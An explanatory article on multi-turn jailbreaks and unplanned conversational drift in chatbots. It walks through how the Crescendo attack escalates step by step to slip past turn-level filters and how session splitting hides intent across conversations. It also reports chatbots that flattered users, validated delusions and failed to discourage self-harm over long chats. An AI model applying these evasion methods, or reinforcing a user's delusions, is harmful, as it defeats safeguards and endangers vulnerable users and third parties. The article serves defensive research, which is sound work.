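# Gradual Multi-Turn Escalation and Natural Conversational Drift in Chatbots

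## What are gradual escalation and natural drift, and what can a safeguard see?

Gradual escalation and natural drift are two ways a chatbot conversation can end in harmful output, meaning text that helps someone hurt other people or that puts the reader in danger. In gradual escalation, the user has a harmful goal from the start and approaches it through steps that each look acceptable. In natural drift, nobody has such a goal, but the conversation still moves toward harmful output through ordinary messages. Both are hard for safeguards to detect because neither has to be visible in any single message. According to Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, most safety mechanisms in interactive systems check one exchange at a time and let the conversation continue as long as no single exchange breaks the rules.

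A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the chatbot. Researchers count turns differently. Mishra and colleagues, for example, count a user's message and the reply to it as one turn, so their eight-turn test conversations contain sixteen messages.

### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. When a user sends a message, according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*, software converts the conversation so far into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with markers that show who is speaking. The model then continues that sequence. Many models also need a final marker that opens the chatbot's turn, and without it they may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

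When the next message arrives, the software repeats this process with a longer sequence. The model has no other record of the conversation. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the standard method as sending the full history with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not come from Claude. A feature still in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a short time instead.

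Some notation makes the rest easier. Write $u_t$ for the message at turn $t$, and $C_t = (u_1, \dots, u_t)$ for the conversation up to and including it. If $u_t$ comes from the user, the model $M$ produces the next message as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far:

$$u_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid C_t)$$

The chatbot's earlier replies are part of $C_t$, so a small concession it makes at turn 6 is still in its input at turn 20. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a study of persistent hostile users, suggests that such concessions may reinforce a harmful trajectory and make further compliance more likely, even when the user's later messages are less openly hostile. This is an interpretation of results from attacks, but the mechanism does not require the user to be an attacker.

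Developers add safety to a language model in layers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, as teaching it to play the character of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers show the model requests it should answer and requests it should decline, and reward it for treating each kind correctly. The method depends on what a request seems to reveal about its sender. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, gives the example of two prompts that ask for exactly the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording made the purpose sound worse.

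Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and the open-weight Qwen3Guard, add another layer. They are separate classifiers that label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. An operator can run one on the user's message before the chatbot answers, on the reply before the user receives it, or on both. Unlike a chatbot with refusal training, which always receives all of $C_t$ as input, a guard model receives only the text that the operator passes to it.

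### Goal, direction, refusal and harm

What separates an attacker from an ordinary user, formally, is one extra variable. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 methods of multi-turn attack, give the attacker a target $T$, the harmful output that the attacker wants. In a simplified form of their notation, the attacker picks each message by a policy $\pi$ that depends on that target and on the conversation so far:

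$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, C_{t-1})$$

Ordinary users also have goals, such as a finished essay or some company at night, but they have no $T$. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) uses "gradual escalation" only for conversations that open on a harmless subject and steer toward a harmful request over 6 to 34 turns. It treats attacks that begin with a harmful request and then press for detail as a separate category. Crescendo, an attack described in 2024, also starts harmlessly and escalates slowly.

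In gradual escalation, the user directs the conversation toward a fixed target. The attacker adjusts to the chatbot's replies, but this changes only the route, not the target. In natural drift, the direction can come from the user, the model or both. For example, a user voices a gloomy thought, the chatbot agrees a little too warmly, and the user takes the agreement as encouragement. After thirty such exchanges, the conversation has ended up somewhere that neither the first message nor any instruction pointed to. One contributor on the model's side is persona drift, a gradual move away from the assistant character established in post-training.

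A user's reaction to a refusal gives a safeguard some evidence of an attack. An attacker who meets a refusal still wants $T$ and tries another approach. Hu and colleagues call this "refusal persistence" and assign 4,657 of the 48,339 attack conversations in their training data to it. But harmless users may persist too. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models on conversations in which a request looks more harmful than its purpose. After a refusal, the user in these tests may explain the purpose, push back, rephrase the request or just say something like "I see". Attackers also rephrase and push back. An explanation of purpose distinguishes harmless users from attackers only if it is true, and a safeguard can't check that directly. In natural drift, there may be no refusal to react to, because no message asks for anything a model would normally decline.

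Escalation and drift also usually harm different people. Attackers mostly want something they can use against a third party, while drift is most likely to harm the user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Lu and colleagues produced a similar breakdown without any attack, in an experiment with a simulated user in emotional distress. Who is harmed can't define the difference, though, because a conversation that nobody planned can also end in harm to someone else. A person who asks about ways to hurt himself is not an adversary, even though he may be in great danger and the request may be one that a chatbot should refuse.

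### Intent and outcome

Whether the user means harm and whether the chatbot produces harmful output are separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases.

| | Harmful output | No harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious intent** | A user who set out to smear a neighbour works up to it over ten messages, and the chatbot writes the false post. | The same user makes the same approach, and the chatbot declines to write the post. |
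| **No malicious intent** | A student chats about exam nerves all evening, and the chatbot ends up praising a plan to go four nights without sleep. | A novelist's questions about a fictional poisoning grow darker with each chapter, and the replies stay at the level of a crime novel. |

Natural drift belongs in the lower-left cell, where the user has no malicious intent but the output is harmful. (A harmful answer to a single innocent question also belongs there, though it involves no drift.) Gradual escalation takes up the whole upper row, because an attempt that fails is still an attack. The user's plan therefore defines escalation, whereas an unplanned conversation counts as natural drift only if it leads to harmful output.

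The novelist example is meant to be hard for detectors to classify. Researchers call such a case a hard negative, a harmless test conversation that resembles an attack in topic or structure. Hu and colleagues build theirs with growing complexity, polite follow-up questions and great length, which are as common in long work sessions with a chatbot as they are in attacks.

Placing a real conversation in the right row is harder than the table makes it look. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people respond to chatbot refusals, presents the same question, word for word, with either a benign or a malicious motive. In the benign version of a question about lighting a fire without matches, the person asking is a camper who wants to learn survival skills. The study's annotation guide includes the label "ambiguous" for requests that could reasonably be read either way depending on context.

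A user may also start with an innocent question, learn something tempting and form a harmful aim at the tenth message. This is neither gradual escalation, because the user had no harmful goal at the outset, nor natural drift, because the later messages are malicious. Mishra and colleagues describe a category that covers this case, "intent drift", in which the goal of a conversation moves from benign to harmful through small changes of topic. Despite its name, it is wider than natural drift, because it doesn't specify whether the user planned the change.

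### What a safeguard takes as input

A safeguard of the kind at issue computes a score $g$, a number that rises with the estimated risk, and acts when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The action may be a refusal, a warning or a call for human review. Safeguards differ in what goes into $g$, and there are three scopes of observation:

| Scope | The safeguard acts when | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | $g(u_t) \geq \tau$ | One message, or one message and its reply |
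| Conversation | $g(C_t) \geq \tau$ | Everything in this conversation so far |
| Cross-conversation | $g(C^{(1)}, \dots, C^{(k)}) \geq \tau$ | Several conversations of the same user |

Each scope needs its own scoring function and threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and the last four user messages, scored alone, get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. A turn-level safeguard lets them all through. A conversation-level safeguard might score the same four messages 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and would act at the last one.

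Mishra and colleagues base a definition on this gap. A conversation shows "conversational risk accumulation" if it violates a policy as a whole, every turn-level score stays below the turn threshold, and some score that takes the history into account reaches its own threshold. A function that gives every conversation the maximum score would satisfy the last condition, so the definition identifies what turn-level checks miss but does not guarantee that a usable detector exists. A usable detector must also score the novelist's conversation below its threshold.

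The line between turn-level and conversation-level safeguards depends on the definition. Li and colleagues call observation turn-level even when a monitor inspects some "local turn context" around the current message. Under the stricter definition in the table, a check that reads the previous three messages or keeps a running total of turn scores is a conversation-level safeguard with a short or crude memory. A safeguard's scope also depends on how an operator deploys it. Llama Guard can classify a message within a multi-turn chat, but it becomes a turn-level check if an operator feeds it one message at a time.

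Safeguards with the widest scope, which includes earlier conversations, are already in use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, at present self-harm and harm to others. It uses them because a request can look benign in one conversation but worrying in light of an earlier one. Li and colleagues also conclude that safeguards need this scope, because some attacks divide a harmful objective among separate conversations so that none contains enough evidence on its own.

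### Counting successes and errors

Three measures are common in this field, illustrated here with invented numbers. Testers run 100 gradual escalation attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations on a chatbot. A judge, often another language model with scoring instructions, finds harmful output in 40 of the 100 attacks, so the attack success rate is 40%. A detector flags 70 of the 100 attacks, a recall of 70%, and 30 of the 1,000 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 3%.

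The attack success rate describes the chatbot under a given attack, and the other two describe the detector. The attack success rate also depends on how many turns the attacker gets. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the judge's score reaches a threshold at any turn within a fixed budget, so a larger budget gives the attacker more chances. They also distinguish the judge, which scores the output against the target $T$, from the monitor, which is the safeguard a deployed system can run and has no access to $T$.

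Recall depends on what counts as an attack, and Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets count every malicious attempt while others count only those that worked. Suppose 36 of the detector's 70 correct flags fell on the 40 successful attacks. If only those 40 count, recall rises to 90% with no change to the detector. If the testers also label the 60 failed attempts "safe", the detector has 64 false alarms in 1,060 safe-labeled conversations, and its false-positive rate doubles to about 6%. Recall also doesn't measure timing, so a flag that comes after the harmful reply has reached the user counts as much as one that comes before.

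### Blocking the output and inferring the intent

A safeguard can be good at stopping harmful output but bad at working out why the conversation led to it, or the reverse. For example, a turn-level check on the chatbot's replies might catch both the false post about the neighbour and the praise for four sleepless nights from the text of each reply alone, without any indication of which user was the attacker.

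OpenAI has moved part of its training toward judging the model's output. Yuan and colleagues' method, safe-completion, scores each reply for safety ($s$) and helpfulness ($h$), both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with the product $h \cdot s$. A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is and whoever asked for it. The user's intent still matters, because under the same policy the model refuses a user who openly declares a wish to harm, even if the request is for general information it could otherwise give.

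Inferring intent means estimating whether a hidden $T$ lies behind the messages. If an attacker and an innocent user write the same messages and receive the same replies, $C_t$ is identical for both, and so is every score that depends on $C_t$ alone. A conversation-level safeguard can therefore separate attackers from innocent users only to the extent that people with a plan tend to write differently from people without one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. The company's automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff review them in context because the automated signals may not fully capture "intent or nuance". The consequences of this review can be more serious than a refused answer, since OpenAI may ban the user and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

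The two tasks are easy to confuse because one label often covers both. Mishra and colleagues label a conversation positive if it violates a policy, whatever the user wanted. Hu and colleagues label a conversation in their training data an attack if any reply contains harmful content that the user elicited "through adversarial manipulation", and safe otherwise. Read literally, that rule would label the student's conversation about sleepless nights "safe", and flagging it would count as a false positive.

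## How does a gradual escalation attack work?

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates gradually. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent. In Crescendo, the user opens with a harmless, general question related to the harmful output they want. Each later request builds on what the model has just written and goes slightly further. Finally, the user asks for that output itself, which the model would probably have refused if asked at the start.

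Microsoft found that its usual prompt filters could not detect Crescendo because no single prompt was a threat and keywords were not enough to identify the attack. Each step also built on the chatbot's previous reply and added only a little to it, which removed many of the signals that would normally reveal an attack. The attack usually took fewer than ten "interaction turns", which probably means exchanges rather than single messages. When Microsoft gave the same detectors more of the conversation, without otherwise improving them, Crescendo became significantly less effective. Microsoft gives no figure for this change, but the result suggests that the detectors had missed the attack partly because they received too little text.

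### Results on the models of 2024

Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand, trying ten tasks on seven systems: ChatGPT (GPT-4), Gemini (Pro and Ultra), Anthropic's chatbot (Claude 2 and Claude 3), and Meta's LLaMA-2 70b and LLaMA-3 70b. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded in all but one of the 70 combinations of task and system, failing only on a drug recipe with Gemini Ultra.

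The 69 successes were not equally dangerous because the ten tasks varied a lot in severity. One task was an expletive-filled rant about inflation, and another was a white nationalist manifesto. In two of the successes, both on Gemini Pro, the model wrote the text but the finished output triggered a filter.

*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) also describes a tool that automates the attack, with GPT-4 writing the attacker's messages. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, the tool's average success rate was 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one run succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests on GPT-4 and for all 50 on Gemini Pro.

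Four rival attacks had average success rates between 22.0% and 40.0% on GPT-4 and between 24.0% and 42.4% on Gemini Pro. Crescendo led them by 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and by 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract gives the lead as 29–61% and 49–71%, which matches those gaps divided by Crescendo's own success rate on each model.

GPT-4 also judged the results. It sometimes stated that a reply completed the task but refused to mark it as a success because doing so would break its safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added a second round of GPT-4 judging to catch these cases and inspected the highest-scoring replies themselves.

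In tests, two defenses that add a safety reminder to every prompt lowered the attack's success rate on some tasks, but it still worked in many cases. In July 2025 Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defense against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's own description of a filter that reads the earlier conversation.

### The foot-in-the-door analogy

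Russinovich and colleagues compare their attack to the foot-in-the-door technique from social psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) found this effect in two experiments, one in which the same person made both requests and one in which different people made them.

The analogy describes models' behavior under Crescendo well. Russinovich and Salem tested the attack on LLaMA-2 70b with three requests that led up to a paragraph containing a swear word. The model complied with the second request 36.2% of the time on its own and 99.99% of the time after the first request. The third request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier requests, but only 17.3% of the time when the first was left out.

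The same experiment shows a limit of the analogy. When the researchers kept the two earlier steps but worded the final request more directly, success fell below 1%. The model had still gone along with both small requests, so earlier agreement alone can't explain the 99.9%.

The explanations for the foot-in-the-door effect in people don't transfer easily to language models either. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviewed the research and identified several psychological processes that can contribute, including self-perception, consistency and commitment. Someone who has signed a petition, for example, may start to think of himself as a supporter of the cause and then be willing to do more for it. Russinovich and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the Crescendo results. They suggest that models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially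 text they generated themselves. This explanation doesn't require a model to have any view of itself.

This fits how a chatbot works, since its earlier answers are part of its input. Russinovich and Salem also took a reply from a successful attack and removed the sentence that had most strongly pushed the model toward the target. The success rate stayed high, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text rather than any one sentence.

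In Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, the effect carried over to a request from someone new. A model's increased willingness, by contrast, lasts only while the text that caused it remains in the input, so the earlier steps have no effect in a new conversation unless a memory feature brings in the old one.

The human effect may not even be strong in a setting that resembles a chat. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* lists "the same person makes both requests" as a condition under which the technique fails, although Freedman and Fraser's first experiment found the effect under that condition. In a chatbot conversation, one user normally makes every request, often within minutes. The analogy is useful for remembering what the attack looks like, but it is weak evidence about why the attack works or how to stop it.

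### Where the harmful intent becomes visible

Other multi-turn attacks spread the harmful intent more widely than Crescendo does. Li and colleagues sort the methods in their August 2026 survey into four types, and one method can belong to several. For a defender, the types differ mainly in how much he has to observe before the intent shows.

| Attack type | Where the harmful intent becomes visible |
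|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Usually in the full conversation |
| Strategy refinement | Usually in the full conversation, including changes in the user's approach |
| Trajectory branching | Across related versions of a conversation, when the defender compares them |
| Session splitting | Across separate conversations, when the defender links them |

Gradual escalation is closest to dialogue escalation, so a safeguard that reads the whole conversation receives the relevant evidence. Trajectory branching is harder to classify because the branches may share an opening and need not be separate conversations in the ordinary sense. A safeguard could read every branch in full, one at a time, and still miss the pattern across them.

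Li and colleagues classify Crescendo as both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. In their detailed coding, dialogue escalation is visible at the level of the conversation, and strategy refinement is visible in a single message. They say the scope needed to see an attack that combines types depends on the combination, which leaves some room for judgment about any particular attack.

They also worked out these scopes by analyzing how the methods operate. Their experiments suggest that the order of an attack's steps matters as well as its length. However, the experiments cover only the first two types and measure attack success rather than detection. The table therefore shows where a defender would have to look, but not how often a real detector would find anything there.

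### Cisco's tests in 2026

Newer models still fail under multi-turn attack, but at very different rates. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report Cisco published in May, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the lowest rate, and 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, the highest.

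| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Under multi-turn attack, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who looked only at single-turn results would miss this difference, because the two models looked about equally safe there. The difference between the two Grok rows comes from one setting, which an application's developer can choose and its users may never see.

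Part of the difference between the columns, whichever is higher, probably comes from the choice of tests, because the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks are different test sets. All three Nova models did much better on the multi-turn set, but extra turns should not make an attacker's job harder, since he could always stop after the first. The Nova results also differ from those of an earlier study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That study found multi-turn attack success rates two to ten times the single-turn ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*.

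Most of the test also covers attacks other than gradual escalation. Conley and Chang divide the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families. Across all models, the Crescendo family had the lowest success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Within every family, the most and least exposed models were at least 79 percentage points apart. The 20.04% can't show that models have become more resistant to Crescendo since the 56.2% recorded on GPT-4 in 2024, because the tasks and the method of counting differ.

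These results are a limited guide to how chatbots behave in everyday use. Conley and Chang accessed the models through programming interfaces, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add. They chose the prompts partly for their high success rates. The results give the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations that ended in harmful output, and a conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without judging the replies again, and they give no measure of how reliable the labels are.

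Cisco also sells AI security products. In slides for its Cisco Live conference, Cisco (2026) promotes its own protections next to its research on attacks. The finding that no model is safe by itself helps to sell those protections. Cisco also says it has ties to two of the developers it tested: it has collaborated with Anthropic on the Mythos Preview model and has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to want a replication by a group without a commercial stake, especially as outsiders cannot easily check the labels.

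In July 2026 the general press covered the research with a more alarming emphasis. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. It also gives success rates from 8% to 88% for 15 models. The May report gives the same range for all the topics and strategies tested, so the 88% is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

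The article also doesn't say how detailed or usable the information was, which matters a great deal for this subject. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's internal testing had shown the same kind of weakness by 2024, when extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. Cisco's May report covered 15 models but not the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI's latest at the time of the article.

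## How does a conversation drift into harm when nobody intends it?

Natural drift can happen in at least three ways. In persona drift, the model gradually stops acting in its assistant character. In amplification, the model agrees with what the user believes or feels, the user becomes more certain, and the next reply starts from the stronger belief. In topic narrowing, a curious user asks one reasonable follow-up question after another until an answer contains detail that could hurt someone. A single conversation can involve all three. Experiments provide evidence for persona drift and amplification, but nobody seems to have tested topic narrowing directly.

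### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured persona drift using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than judging drift from the text alone. They needed models whose internals they could read, so they chose the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues started with 275 characters, from consultants and tutors to jesters, ghosts and oracles. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play each character, for a total of 1,200 replies per character. Lu and colleagues used another language model to judge which replies were in character, then averaged the activations from those replies for each character. The result is a role vector, a long list of numbers that summarizes the model's internal state while it plays that character.

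Each model also answered the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis $v$ is the average activation of those default replies, $a_0$, minus the mean of the $K$ role vectors $a_k$ from replies that fully adopted a character:

$$v = a_0 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

For any later reply with average activation $h_t$, the projection $\langle h_t, v \rangle$ is high when the model's internal state resembles its default assistant state and low when it is closer to role-play.

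Moving a model along this axis also changes what it writes. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, it normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it. After Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. The axis therefore partly influences the model's behavior rather than only reflecting it.

### Which conversations cause persona drift

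To track the projection through a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. There were 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each conversation had up to 15 turns, where a turn probably means an exchange.

All three models stayed close to their default state in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness, whichever model played the user, even though none of the simulated users was trying to jailbreak them.

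The projection fell after users disclosed something painful, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or asked what being a model feels like. It also fell after requests to write in a particular author's voice, although writing conversations as a whole caused little drift. Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and practical how-to questions kept the projection high.

The user's latest message alone predicted much of where the next reply would land on the axis, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77. It predicted very little of the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). The model therefore seems to react mainly to what the user has just written, with little tendency to keep drifting on its own. It drifts further as the messages become more intimate or probing. The earlier conversation still matters because it shapes what the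 user writes next.

### From persona drift to harmful replies

A model that has left its assistant character is not necessarily dangerous, so Lu and colleagues separately tested how often it is, using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they put the model into one of the 275 roles and asked something unrelated. In the second, they asked one of 440 openly harmful questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack.

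The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

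The experiment is useful evidence about a model's vulnerability, but it doesn't measure harm in natural drift. It used role instructions to shift the model's behavior, then asked questions that an attacker might ask. A lonely user who has talked with a chatbot for an hour does neither. Lu and colleagues address that situation with case studies, in which a person or another model played a user whose behavior might bring out worrying replies.

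In one of them, the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were concerned. Qwen had hedged at first, but now told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Qwen promised a withdrawn user lifelong companionship and did not suggest talking to anyone else. These cases show that persona drift can accompany serious harm without an attack, but not how often this happens.

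### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a floor $\tau$. If $v$ has length 1, the rule for an activation $h$ is:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the floor is 10, an activation with a projection of 14 stays as it is, while one with a projection of 4 gets just enough of $v$ added to raise its projection to 10. Nothing else about the activation changes. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections they had collected earlier, which is roughly the default assistant's average. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

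The main test used persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may slightly overstate how well capping works, because Lu and colleagues chose the best setting by its results on these same tests.

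To test capping on natural drift, the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and stopped encouraging the user's theories. Llama, which had originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, now responded to the message as a sign of serious distress. The replay is a limited test because a real user would have received different replies from the start and might have written something else.

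Capping helped against both attacks and unplanned drift without any estimate of what the user wanted. It acts on the model's state, which can be similar in the two cases. But it may do little against an attack that leaves the assistant character intact.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the chatbots most people use. The domain experiment used simulated users, and no human study has confirmed the drift yet. None of the three models was a frontier model or ran with a reasoning mode. The measurements require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't repeat them on closed models.

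### How agreement builds on itself

A chatbot can amplify a user's beliefs without any change in its character. Users often give good ratings to replies they agree with, and developers train chatbots partly on such feedback. This encourages sycophancy, a bias toward telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that sycophancy can mislead even people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

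A simplified example with invented numbers shows how repeated agreement from a chatbot can make a user too confident. She starts by giving a strange idea a 10% chance of being true. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements, her confidence is 78%. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, her confidence should have stayed at 10%.

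Each reply can look like ordinary warmth. *AI Psychosis* (2026) paraphrases a conversation in which GPT-5 tells a simulated user that Mira, an imagined figure, feels like someone who has been real all along. In its next reply, GPT-5 says the user's account sounds like memory rather than fantasy. By turn 17, it says the account feels "deeply, unmistakably real".

Users can also influence the chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) splits sycophancy into reinforcement, in which the chatbot strengthens the user's belief, and mirroring, in which the chatbot adopts it. The paper reports initial evidence for both. This matches the clinical picture in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which describes most cases of so-called AI psychosis as beginning with innocuous everyday use and gradually spiraling, but cautions that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause these episodes.

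### Delusions over many turns

Several studies from 2026 test the chatbot's half of this loop. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of earlier conversation on a chatbot's replies. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. The team then gave five other models the same test prompts with none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

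GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly with more history. They often used the relationship built up in the conversation, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies before trying to redirect Lee. A long delusional history therefore doesn't push every model toward harm. It also contains more evidence that something is wrong, which some models use.

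*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 stretches of real conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. Allan Brooks, whose own conversations with ChatGPT are a documented case of drift, helped connect the researchers with participants. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, which was left out of the history used for later messages.

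When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Moore and colleagues also estimated the effect of each additional 100 messages, after accounting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. Relationship-building behavior, such as expressing romantic affinity, rose by about 6 percentage points and delusional behavior by about 4, while efforts to discourage harm fell by about 4.

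The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero, which is surprising if flattery drives the spiral. This may be because much of Moore and colleagues' sycophancy category covers praise and claims that the user's ideas are of grand significance. Mirroring, or adopting the user's view of the world, would instead count in the delusional category, which did increase.

GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but Moore and colleagues had picked these stretches of conversation because they contained harmful behavior, so almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet its rate was 50.3% when they ran it again.

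Noticing the problem isn't enough either. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who slides from odd experiences into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to describe the situation in clinical terms on day 3 and told the user to stop relying on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same change abruptly on day 21. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, and their replies became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse.

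GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the crisis on day 7 and described it consistently from day 21, but it never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues had only one conversation per model, so small differences between the models mean little. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also found a gap between recognition and action when it compared simulated users who have delusions with matched users who are only distressed. When open-source models validated what a user said, 73% to 81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusion conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the distress-only ones. The models could identify the user's distress when asked to, but often didn't act on it when it was expressed through a delusion.

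In most of these designs, the user's messages are scripted or recorded and can't respond to the tested model. The experiments therefore show whether a chatbot would encourage a delusion that is already growing, but not whether its replies would make the delusion grow. Some also build the deterioration into the script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier benchmark, places a mundane task in turns 1 to 3, the first delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6 and growing isolation in turns 7 to 9. Researchers also usually test models through programming interfaces and, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, almost never through the apps where people have these conversations.

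### Ordinary conversations that started clean

People with delusions are a small and unusual group. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, looked for problems in more ordinary chats. Their benchmark, first released in May 2026 and since extended to newer models, draws on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It checks replies against a code of conduct for social behavior that forbids chatbots from flattering users, claiming to have emotions, trying to replace human company or using hooks to keep people chatting.

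The multi-turn part began with 55,207 conversations of two to five exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply had followed the code. Automated judges kept casual and personal chat and searched the later replies for violations. After a manual review, 229 conversations remained. That is 0.4% of the starting number, but it isn't the rate at which conversations drift, because screening stopped at the first message in a conversation that wasn't chat and so missed most of the later replies.

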